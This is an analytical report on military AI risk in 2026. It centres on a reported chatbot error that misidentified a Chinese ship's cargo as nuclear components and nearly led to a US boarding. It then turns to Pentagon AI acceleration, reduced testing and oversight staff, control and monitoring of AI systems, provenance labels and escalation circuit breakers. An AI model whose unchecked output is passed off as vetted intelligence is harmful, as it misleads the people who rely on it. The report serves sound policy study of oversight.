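Alimardani and Rigot want cameras and editing software to record a picture's provenance by default, and platforms to preserve that record when users upload the picture. This could have helped to defend the photo of the graves, though a picture without such a record would not necessarily be fake. Recording provenance would also create risks for witnesses, who may need to hide where they were, so Alimardani and Rigot recommend recording apps that let witnesses encrypt and control the identifying data.

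Public evidence shows what hit a building much better than it shows why someone chose the building as a target. Satellite images of Minab, for example, could not have revealed the outdated entry in the American database.

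## The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military, according to CNN. It described the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were preparing to board the ship when officials discovered that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The mistaken US strike on the school in Minab had left missile fragments, damage and video that let investigators work out what had hit the school, but the false report left no such evidence. The public learned of it only when CNN reported it on 18 September.

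If CNN's account is right, AI produced the original error here, which nobody has shown for Minab. But the public evidence is much thinner.

### From a manifest to a boarding party

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a document that caused alarm as soon as it circulated. Their account for CNN gives roughly this sequence:

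1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, produced intelligence about the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo.
2. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about that intelligence.
3. The chatbot combined public information with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
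5. The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board it, and military aircraft took off.
6. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found the error and called off the boarding.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage describing what each of CNN's four anonymous sources said. All four described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third source said aircraft were in the air.

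It is unclear how the secret material reached the chatbot. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which follows CNN closely, describes the chatbot combining public information with signals intelligence "in government holdings", which suggests the tool had access to classified databases. But according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed the classified material to the chatbot. If the tool found the intercepts itself, the analyst may never have read them. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, and a former senior official told the network that the government's internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones.

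The kind of mistake is also unknown. The chatbot may have invented an item, misread an ambiguous description or drawn a wrong conclusion from a correct one. Pumps, valves and machine tools can have both civilian and nuclear uses, so the answer may not have looked absurd to the analyst.

### A chatbot's answer in a standard format

The first use of AI produced the false claim. The second added no evidence but probably helped the claim spread. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian translation of much of CNN's article, says the analyst produced the type of document that military officials trust. Schuler (2026) likewise infers in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

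When analysts write reports themselves, officers have good reason to take such a format as a sign that someone has weighed the sources and considered how far they support the conclusion. Writing the report is also a weak check, because an analyst who has to set out the evidence for each sentence may notice that some of it is missing. A language model can produce the same headings and measured tone without any of that work.

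The rule for combining reports, used earlier for NATO, shows how much the format could matter. Suppose officers initially see a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a particular ship is carrying nuclear components, and that the chatbot's finding has a strength of 10.

| How an officer treats the report | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| As the chatbot's answer in a new format | 10 to 99 | 9% |
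| As a second, human judgement of equal strength | 100 to 99 | 50% |

The numbers are invented. A 9% chance might justify asking for more intelligence, while a 50% chance might seem to justify sending a boarding party. Reformatting has a strength of 1, so it should not change the odds.

The report apparently did not make AI's role clear, since officials discovered it only when they looked more closely. Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule might not have helped, because it covers assessments that support nuclear planning and this was a report about a cargo. Readers could also start to ignore a general label such as "produced with AI" once most reports carried it, much as the Therac-25's operators stopped paying attention to its error messages. Linking each claim to the line of the manifest or the intercept that supports it would be more useful, because an officer could then check whether the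 original mentioned nuclear components.

### Where a check could have caught the error

Several people and at least two uses of AI came between the manifest and the boarding party, but most of these steps included no independent check.

| Step | Evidence it could add | Independent check on the cargo? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot combines the sources | Public records and intercepts that might contradict the manifest | Only if somebody reads them separately |
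| AI drafts the report | None | No |
| Other units read the report | None, unless they ask for the original intelligence | No |
| Aircraft locate the ship | Its position, course and outward appearance | No |
| Officials re-examine the report | The manifest and other original intelligence | Probably, but the method is not public |

A chatbot that has already linked the manifest with nuclear equipment may interpret a vague intercept in the same way, so the intercept may not be independent corroboration. A similar problem can arise when a single model interprets both satellite and radar data.

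The row about aircraft is an inference, because CNN did not report what the aircraft were doing. If they found a Chinese ship where the report had placed one, officers could easily have become more confident in the whole report, even though nobody could have checked the contents of a closed container from the air.

The analyst was the first person who could have stopped the error. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes two studies that may help explain why the analyst didn't. Researchers at Wharton found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on them even when they know the answer is wrong. A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's default way of interacting made users more confident but brought them "no closer to the truth". Neither study concerns this analyst, who may have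 been working to a deadline with no access to a cargo specialist.

Some older intelligence officials who spoke to CNN blamed AI for pushing analysts to produce and share intelligence faster. Several of CNN's sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without enough questioning. An article published by both Defense One and Washington Technology quotes a warning that AI can also discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions.

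The final review caught the error, but it is unclear how reassuring that is. Such a review may be routine for every proposed boarding, or the ship's crew may have been lucky that one officer asked an unusual question. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has disclosed which checks the report had passed before it reached the people preparing the operation.

Officials found that the report was wrong about the cargo and that AI had helped to write it. It would also be useful to know which they discovered first. If noticing the AI made them suspicious, better labelling could have stopped the error much sooner, although the use of AI does not prove that a report is false. If they went back to the manifest first, the case would instead show the importance of access to original evidence.

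The claim was also unusually likely to attract scrutiny because it involved nuclear weapons and a Chinese ship. A false report about a lorry depot might have gone unchecked, as the outdated label in Minab did. One of CNN's sources said that this hallucination was not an isolated case in the intelligence agencies, but there is no public count of the others or record of what they led to.

TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If, hypothetically, one prompt in a million led to a false claim serious enough to start an operation, 20 million prompts would produce 20 such claims. Most prompts probably concern routine office work, and it is unclear whether the analyst used this service. But, as with the Patriots in 2003, even a very rare error can recur when a system is used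 this much. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI output.

### Four sources and many retellings

Four sources are better than the one official the Associated Press relied on after the explosion in Przewodów, but the four may have learned of the episode from the same briefing or from one another. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so the public knows that officials judged the report to be wrong but has not seen their evidence.

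Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon responded to CNN. US Central Command did not immediately answer a separate request, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. No public confirmation, denial or inquiry appears to have followed by early December 2026.

Later articles do not make the story more certain if they all rely on CNN, and some have changed its details. One source told CNN both that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". The Indian Express and TechRadar each attribute the two remarks to different sources, so readers would mistake one source for two.

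Other changes make the episode more dramatic or more definite:

- Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, although CNN reported only that the intelligence about the manifest had come from there.
- A boarding becomes an attack in Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.
- TechRadar's headline turns components into "nuclear arms".
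- "A war" becomes "World War III" in The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*.
- The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds, without giving a source, that the ship continued its commercial voyage.

These changes are small compared with the false stories about Minab, and they did not require AI. The wording still matters, because a ship carrying possible components calls for a different response from one carrying a bomb.

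### The reaction in China

Chinese state media relayed the story within a day. *最新爆料！美军险因AI军情报告冲上中国船只* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reposts an item from the state broadcaster's website. The longer *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), in the Chinese edition of the Global Times (环球时报), adds that the supposed components were on their way to Iran. AFP reported that CNN had not given the ship's destination.

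The English edition asked Chinese specialists for their views. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who called cooperation on AI safety a practical requirement for managing crises. He said China and the United States could cooperate without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking intelligence against several sources. This would help only if the sources were independent of one another.

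Chinese officials do not appear to have protested publicly about the ship. They may have seen little to gain, since nobody had boarded it or published its name. In March, before the story broke, a spokesman for China's defence ministry had warned that unrestricted military AI could cause a disaster like the one in the film *The Terminator*, according to 經濟通's *劍指美國AI軍事化，中國國防部：反對利用AI損害他國主權和領土安全*. A week after CNN's report, Washington announced a US–China channel for AI incidents, but there is no public evidence that the ship was the reason.

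Some Chinese social media users rejected the focus on AI and accused the US military of blaming software for its own poor analysis, the Chinese edition reported. They cited the false intelligence about weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of Iraq and the bombing of the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. An earlier case involving a Chinese ship is a closer comparison.

### The Yinhe in 1993

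In the summer of 1993, the United States accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents to Iran. China denied it. American forces followed the ship, which spent weeks at sea unable to unload. The governments eventually agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, but the United States refused to apologise.

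| | Yinhe, 1993 | Unnamed ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged cargo | Ingredients for chemical weapons | Components of a nuclear weapons programme |
| Role of AI | None | A chatbot misidentified the cargo, according to CNN |
| China's chance to answer | Washington put the accusation to Beijing | None is known |
| What exposed the error | A search of the ship | A review of the report before the boarding |
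| Known harm | Weeks of delay and a lasting grievance | None |

In the Yinhe affair, long before chatbots existed, American intelligence was badly wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo, and human analysts and officials held to the claim for weeks. The users who complained about blame-shifting therefore have a point. A government that acts on uncertain intelligence about cargo will sometimes stop the wrong ship, whether or not it uses AI.

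AI probably reduced the work needed to make the error convincing. According to CNN, one analyst with a chatbot in 2026 could interpret a manifest, combine it with secret intelligence and issue a finished report. Without the chatbot, the analyst might have had to consult specialists in shipping, signals and nuclear equipment, any of whom could have objected. This is an inference about how the analyst would have worked without AI, and a hurried analyst in 1993 could also have failed to consult specialists.

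Officials in 2026 found the mistake before anyone boarded the ship, whereas in 1993 it took a physical search to settle the matter. A chatbot's answer may be easier to discredit than an informant's story because a reviewer can check it against the documents behind it. But the two cases differ in too many other ways, including the war with Iran, to credit AI with the faster correction.

Washington raised the Yinhe accusation through diplomatic channels, so China could deny it and negotiate a search. This was slow and humiliating for China, but it made the intelligence less likely to lead directly to the use of force. The 2026 plan had no known step of this kind between the report and the boarding. Officers who believed that the cargo was nuclear and that the crew could hide it or throw it overboard might have thought it too risky to warn the ship's owner or government.

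### What a boarding might have caused

Any account of what would have happened next is conjecture, including the source's remark that the report "almost started a war". A conflict with China that resulted from a boarding would have been inadvertent escalation. The crew might have cooperated, and the Americans might have found ordinary goods and left. China would then probably have protested, as it did over the Yinhe. The danger would have been much greater if the crew had resisted and someone had died, or if a Chinese warship had been nearby.

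One event from the same war gives limited support to the less alarming possibility. In April 2026, President Trump suggested that a vessel US forces had intercepted in the Strait of Hormuz might have been carrying a "gift from China" to Iran. China's foreign ministry dismissed the claim and repeated that the country complied with its international obligations, according to The Sentinel's *China rebukes President Donald Trump over claim of ‘gift’ to Iran*. But that dispute concerned an alleged Chinese cargo, and China could have responded more strongly if armed Americans had boarded a Chinese ship to search for nuclear components that did not exist. It might also have found it hard to believe that a chatbot was to blame.

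## Control and restraint in the US military in 2025 and 2026

Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship because somebody rechecked the report before the operation began. How often that happens depends on control and restraint. *Control* is the ability to understand, stop or recall a system, and an operator has lost it if a drone flies on after being ordered home. *Restraint* consists of the rules, staff and habits that make people pause before they use a system or act on its output. A unit can have control of a drone but lack restraint if no rule or colleague prompts the operator to consider calling it back.

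The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is controllable. This means that people can monitor a system's operation and results, and correct it when necessary. They do not have to understand why it produced a result. An operator who sees only results may not correct a faulty system until after its first mistake, which is too late if that mistake is a missile launch.

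### How operators lose control

Most military drones need a constant link to a person who flies them and chooses their targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that jamming, terrain or distance can cut the link, and most of these drones then crash or drift off course. Engineers can let a drone navigate and find targets by itself, but they have to decide in advance what it does when the link fails. If it turns back, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it carries on, nobody can recall it when the target turns out to be a mistake. Lost communications can also cut a crew off from people with better information, as happened to the Patriot battery in Kuwait in 2003.

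Language models are hard to control because their answers do not reliably show where a claim came from or how likely it is to be wrong. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites results from HalluLens, a 2025 test of hallucination. Leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and invented answers up to 94% of the time when asked about things that do not exist. The models tested are older than those now in use, and a model will probably invent less when an analyst gives it documents to work from.

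It is also unclear who will monitor the Pentagon's AI systems once they are deployed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. Ten projects cannot represent 300, and some were at an early stage, but nobody can correct a system in time without monitoring it.

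The experts Kunertova consulted warned that operators' skill at a task can fade once a machine does it, because they get less practice. Operators may also fall behind when the machine changes. Suppose a model makes one serious error in 500 outputs and an analyst reads ten outputs a day. The analyst will see such an error about once every ten working weeks. If a new model arrives every three months, the analyst will have seen roughly one of the old model's serious errors before having to learn how the new one behaves.

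### The AI Acceleration Strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy (2026) of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy was one of three memos he issued that day, and he gave a speech about the new approach on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

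The strategy made several changes that affect restraint:

- The Pentagon must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" slow the department down.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, so a supplier cannot add stricter limits of its own.
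- Three million civilian and military personnel are to have access to leading AI models through GenAI.mil, at all classification levels.

GenAI.mil had already opened the month before, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

Hegseth told officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. He did not ask them to measure how often it is wrong or how many of its errors people catch. The nearest requirement is a benchmark for "model objectivity", which he presented mainly as a defence against ideological bias. In the error-passing model, the strategy raises the number of outputs without tracking the error rate or the miss rates of the checks, so a programme could do well on speed and use while more errors got through.

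Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers should have been removed sooner, but argue that the Pentagon lacks the staff, rules and facilities to evaluate what it now buys so quickly. On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply AI for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry also report that it missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

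Their complaint that NSPM-11 put no office in charge of making AI reliable is only partly fair. Trump gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, but he did not set aside money for the work. He also ordered that no company should be able to disable or substantially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a tool during a battle, but a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault will need the government's approval before switching the model off.

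### Fewer people to object

Seven months before the strategy, Hegseth began cutting the Pentagon's independent test office, which oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions. He wrote in a memo dated 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that a review had found redundant and non-essential work there. Military Times (2025) reported that he cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) puts the expected saving at $300 million a year.

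Figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show that the Pentagon later restored some of the posts:

| | Before the cut | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, which the GAO attributed to several factors. The shorter list only partly offset the staff cut, and the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to almost four. Staff told the GAO that they now oversaw some programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with faults nobody had documented.

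The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach staff the department's guidelines, received permission in 2023 to hire ten people. It had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Four of the ten officials in the GAO's survey said the requirements for their projects did not match the guidelines. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendation to address the staff shortage.

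Hegseth also made deep cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and in 2025 he dismissed senior military lawyers. On 28 September 2026, he ordered that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request to use such a weapon must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. This requirement could expose lazy refusals, but it also gives unsure officials a reason to approve requests.

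### The present state of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main written restraint on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some of these weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

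Outsiders have found it hard to tell how much the directive restrains anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or officials had waived it, which the deputy secretary can do "in cases of urgent military need". ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists a provision that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain it.

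In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and reviewed every year after that. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

Specialists disagree about what the update should change. CSIS's paper argues that the directive's definition already describes what targeting software will soon do, and that the directive should explicitly cover this software as well as drones and missiles. This would close the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways identified, at least for software that can choose and attack targets on its own. It would not clearly cover a system like Maven as used by US forces at Minab, because people still approved the targets. Just Security argues for tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, because officials and critics often treat "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised"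 and "lethal autonomous" weapons as the same thing.

The military's targeting doctrine has moved ahead of the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person now starts each action. This passage is a forecast in a chapter on the future, so it doesn't show that US forces already work this way. The revision states that relying on AI requires clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any, though it does add material on reducing civilian harm.

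New organisations may soon put the rules under more pressure. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and its planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. They wrote in a memo of 30 November that the secretary can "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the required legislation, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

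### The case for moving faster

Hegseth's supporters have a serious argument that caution can also get people killed. In his counter-drone memo, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. Defences failed to stop a drone that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March 2026, though there is no evidence that slow approval was to blame. The argument is strongest for defences against weapons already in the air and weaker for a planned attack on a building, because the building can usually still be attacked after another day of checking.

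Officials also argue that rivals will not wait. The revised doctrine suggests that enemies' progress in AI may force the United States to adopt completely autonomous systems. CSIS's paper calls indefinite caution "not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from fully autonomous drones in Ukraine. Yet the paper concludes that nobody has fielded a drone that can operate by itself from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. The United States may therefore have more time for testing than talk of a race implies. The paper recommends using that time to experiment in American exercises and carefully evaluate where the systems fail.

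Third, officials argue that the law has not changed. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department's announcement of the counter-drone memo as reproduced by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, states that the memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

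Much of the restraint in the US military was never required by statute. Directive 3000.09, the responsible-AI guidelines and many test requirements are internal policy. A commander can obey every law and still have fewer people nearby who might question a decision. Command responsibility also works mainly after the harm, when an inquiry establishes who decided what. NSPM-11 makes commanders accountable for some uses of AI, but that passage mainly concerns censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not mistaken strikes.

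### Whether the cuts caused a failure

No public source shows that a particular cut caused a particular failure, though some links are more plausible than others.

| Change | Failure it might help to explain | Evidence for a link | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer civilian-harm specialists | The strike on the school in Minab | None of them reviewed the site | Evidence that a review would have revealed the school |
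| A smaller test office | Staff at CENTCOM who wrongly expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Full trials can reveal what users misunderstand | Evidence that the office would have tested Maven for this |
| Dismissal of senior lawyers | Minab | Lawyers take part in reviews of targets | Evidence that a lawyer had doubts and kept quiet |
| The AI strategy | Minab | It told staff to value speed | Evidence that it changed how anyone handled the file |
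| Chatbots for millions of personnel | The false report about the Chinese ship | An analyst used a chatbot | Confirmation that it was one of the newly released tools |

The case about civilian-harm staff is the strongest, because officials have identified a review that did not take place. The case against the strategy is weak because Hegseth signed it only 50 days before the strike on Minab, and US forces had already been using Maven for years. Keeping the senior lawyers would not have corrected the label that reviewers saw.

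The GAO's report on the test office is good evidence of a greater risk, but it does not connect the cuts with any accident. In October 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025), which was also a warning about the future.

Better evidence would take years to collect. Auditors could compare the number of faults troops found after delivery in programmes that left the test office's list with the number in similar programmes that stayed on it. They would have to allow for the possibility that the office dropped the safer programmes first. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, recommends independent boards to investigate every failure involving AI. These boards could also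 record which checks were available and who skipped them.

### Provenance labels

According to TechRadar's account of CNN's reporting, there is no common standard for verifying AI-assisted intelligence, officials described different ways of checking it, and organisations use different AI systems. The claim that there is no common standard rests on CNN's reporting, and classified rules may exist. The standard testing methods that Trump ordered would help show how often a model is wrong in general, but an officer reading one report needs to know whether that report's claim is right.

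A mandatory provenance label could help. The Pentagon already has a similar requirement for software. Under rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, programmers must record which models and versions they used and treat AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to code that affects safety or security.

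An equivalent rule for intelligence could work as follows:

1. The software records the model, its version and every document it used.
2. It links each claim in the draft to the passage that is supposed to support it.
3. A named person opens those passages and marks each claim as confirmed, doubtful or unsupported.
4. The system refuses to send the report as a basis for using force until somebody has checked the important claims.
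5. The record stays attached when another headquarters copies or summarises the report.

In the ship case, the third step would have required the analyst to go back to the manifest. Checking a report with 20 important claims, at two minutes each, takes 40 minutes. That is reasonable before a boarding but impossible when a missile is on its way, so the rule would need an exception for immediate self-defence, which commanders would be tempted to apply too broadly.

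The label could fail in other ways. A model may cite a real document that does not support the claim, and a tired analyst may mark the claim as confirmed without reading the document. Readers may also assume that a report without a label involved no AI, which would help anyone who hides its use. As with NATO's data tags, the record can disappear when somebody retypes a claim or removes secret details before sharing a report.

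Intelligence is also harder to verify than software. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but an analyst often cannot test a claim about a container in the middle of the ocean. Even a perfect source label would only lead the analyst to the manifest, which could be false. The old database entry for the school in Minab had a genuine official source, so a label that named the source but not when the entry was last checked might have made it look more trustworthy.

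### Circuit breakers

An automatic pause is meant to slow down a whole battle, whereas a label slows down a single report. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, takes the idea from stock market circuit breakers. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, and human investors worsened the fall by selling too. Exchanges already had circuit breakers that stopped all trading after a large fall, and they then added breakers for individual shares.

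The proposal would combine several wartime measurements, such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon, into an escalation score. If the score rose too fast, AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would pause or reduce their attacks. Sensors would keep working so that commanders could find out what was happening. A treaty would require every state to build the mechanism into its systems.

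The comparison is flawed because a stock exchange can stop everyone's trading at once, but, as the proposal acknowledges, no one can do the same for two armies. The treaty is supposed to solve this, but a state could install a circuit breaker to satisfy inspectors, then remove it with a software update. Jamming could also block the order to pause, so each weapon would need its own breaker and might then judge the situation from very little information.

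Planned offensives are another difficulty for breakers. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and Kane and Chaudhry's total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days averages about 340 a day. A breaker triggered by the pace of attacks could have tripped on the first day, but the government wanted that pace, and its commanders would surely have raised the limit or switched the breaker off in advance. Breakers are therefore better suited to escalation that neither side has planned.

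An enemy could also trigger the breaker on purpose. It might send hundreds of cheap drones across two borders to raise the score, wait for the defender's AI systems to pause, and then attack with artillery and crewed aircraft that the treaty doesn't cover. The proposal deals mainly with a different tactic, in which an aggressor keeps its attacks just below the limit. It treats short-term defeats for defenders as an acceptable risk for preventing a larger war.

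Whether that price is worth paying depends on a comparison:

*a pause is worthwhile if: chance that the escalation rests on an error × harm avoided > chance that the attack is real × harm from pausing*

Suppose an avoided war counts as 1,000 units of harm. The other numbers are also invented.

| Situation | Benefit of pausing | Cost of pausing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of error, and the enemy does not expect the pause | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 0.95 × 20 = 19 | Pause |
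| 5% chance of error, and the enemy has prepared to exploit the pause | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 0.95 × 60 = 57 | Do not pause |
| The enemy often trips the breaker, so only 2% of alarms rest on errors | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 0.98 × 60 = 58.8 | Do not pause |

Designers could make the trick harder by keeping the limits secret or varying them, but a secret limit is hard to write into a treaty and doesn't reassure a rival. They could exempt defensive weapons, but an army under fire will argue that destroying the enemy's launchers is defence.

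A national breaker could avoid some of these problems by responding to a force's own mistakes instead of the enemy's activity. For example, if officers discovered two outdated records among the day's targets, the system would hold strikes on all other targets with records of the same age until somebody had checked those records against new images. Weapons defending troops would keep operating. An enemy could still try to plant false evidence of mistakes, but it would have to deceive the people who check the records, which is harder than flying drones across a border. This pause could not stop two armies from reacting to each other, and it would not respond to an error that nobody had noticed.

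## How rivals read accidents and how states explain them

When an error leads to an attack, the attacking state has to persuade its rival that the attack was a mistake. This is much harder once people have died or a weapon has crossed a border. In 1979, Brezhnev complained about a false American missile warning even though he accepted that it was an error and no missile had been launched. The United States faced the harder problem in 1988 and India in 2022, though neither accident involved AI in the modern sense.

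### What the Vincennes crew saw and believed

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655, bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft automatically, detected the airliner at once. Seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

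US Navy investigators later examined the data that Aegis had recorded. It showed the aircraft climbing, which the crew had mistaken for a descent partly because of the display that Ding describes. It also showed a civilian identification code, but the crew had believed that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. That mistake began when an operator reported a code that Iranian F-14s used. Investigators thought his equipment was still searching the area around the airport after the airliner had left, and had probably picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground. They also concluded that crew members under stress had fitted what they saw to the attack they expected.

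After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iranian leaders called the act deliberate. The airliner had been on a scheduled flight inside a recognised air corridor, and the US Navy had sunk Iranian warships less than three months earlier. Iranian officials also refused to believe that one of the world's most advanced warships could mistake an airliner for a much smaller fighter. The technology's reputation therefore made the American explanation harder to believe. A government that has praised its military AI as exceptionally accurate could likewise struggle to convince rivals that a crude error was an accident.

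The United States admitted on the same day that it had shot the aircraft down, but it got important details wrong. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the aircraft had been outside its corridor and descending towards the ship. In August, the Navy's own investigation contradicted both statements. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, which Washington had denied. By then the ship's captain had received a medal for his time in command. These events gave Iranians good reason to distrust American accounts, but they are not evidence that the crew knew it was firing at an airliner.

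Washington expressed regret without accepting legal liability. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families as part of a settlement of Iran's case at the International Court of Justice.

Iran treated the shootdown of its airliner as deliberate but did not escalate the war. About two weeks later, it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq. Some historians think Iran's leaders had taken the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to join the war openly. Iran was also losing ground to Iraq, so it is hard to say how much the shootdown influenced its decision.

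### The missile that India fired by accident

On the evening of 9 March 2022, a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile took off from northern India. According to Pakistan's military, which tracked it on radar, it flew towards an Indian firing range and then turned into Pakistan. It spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace and came down near the town of Mian Channu about seven minutes after launch. It carried no explosive warhead but damaged some property.

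Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day, and India admitted responsibility only on 11 March. India blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident deeply regrettable. The two armies' heads of operations have a hotline, but India reportedly did not use it to warn Pakistan. Pakistan's national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, questioned whether India could handle such weapons safely. His government summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad and demanded a joint investigation, which never took place. India's official explanation shifted from equipment failure to human error when its own inquiry found that officers had departed from standard procedures. The air force dismissed three of them in August.

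Bloomberg reported at the time that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong with the launch. If so, Pakistan showed restraint before India had explained the launch. A single missile that carried no warhead, hit nothing of military value and was not followed by another did not look much like an attack.

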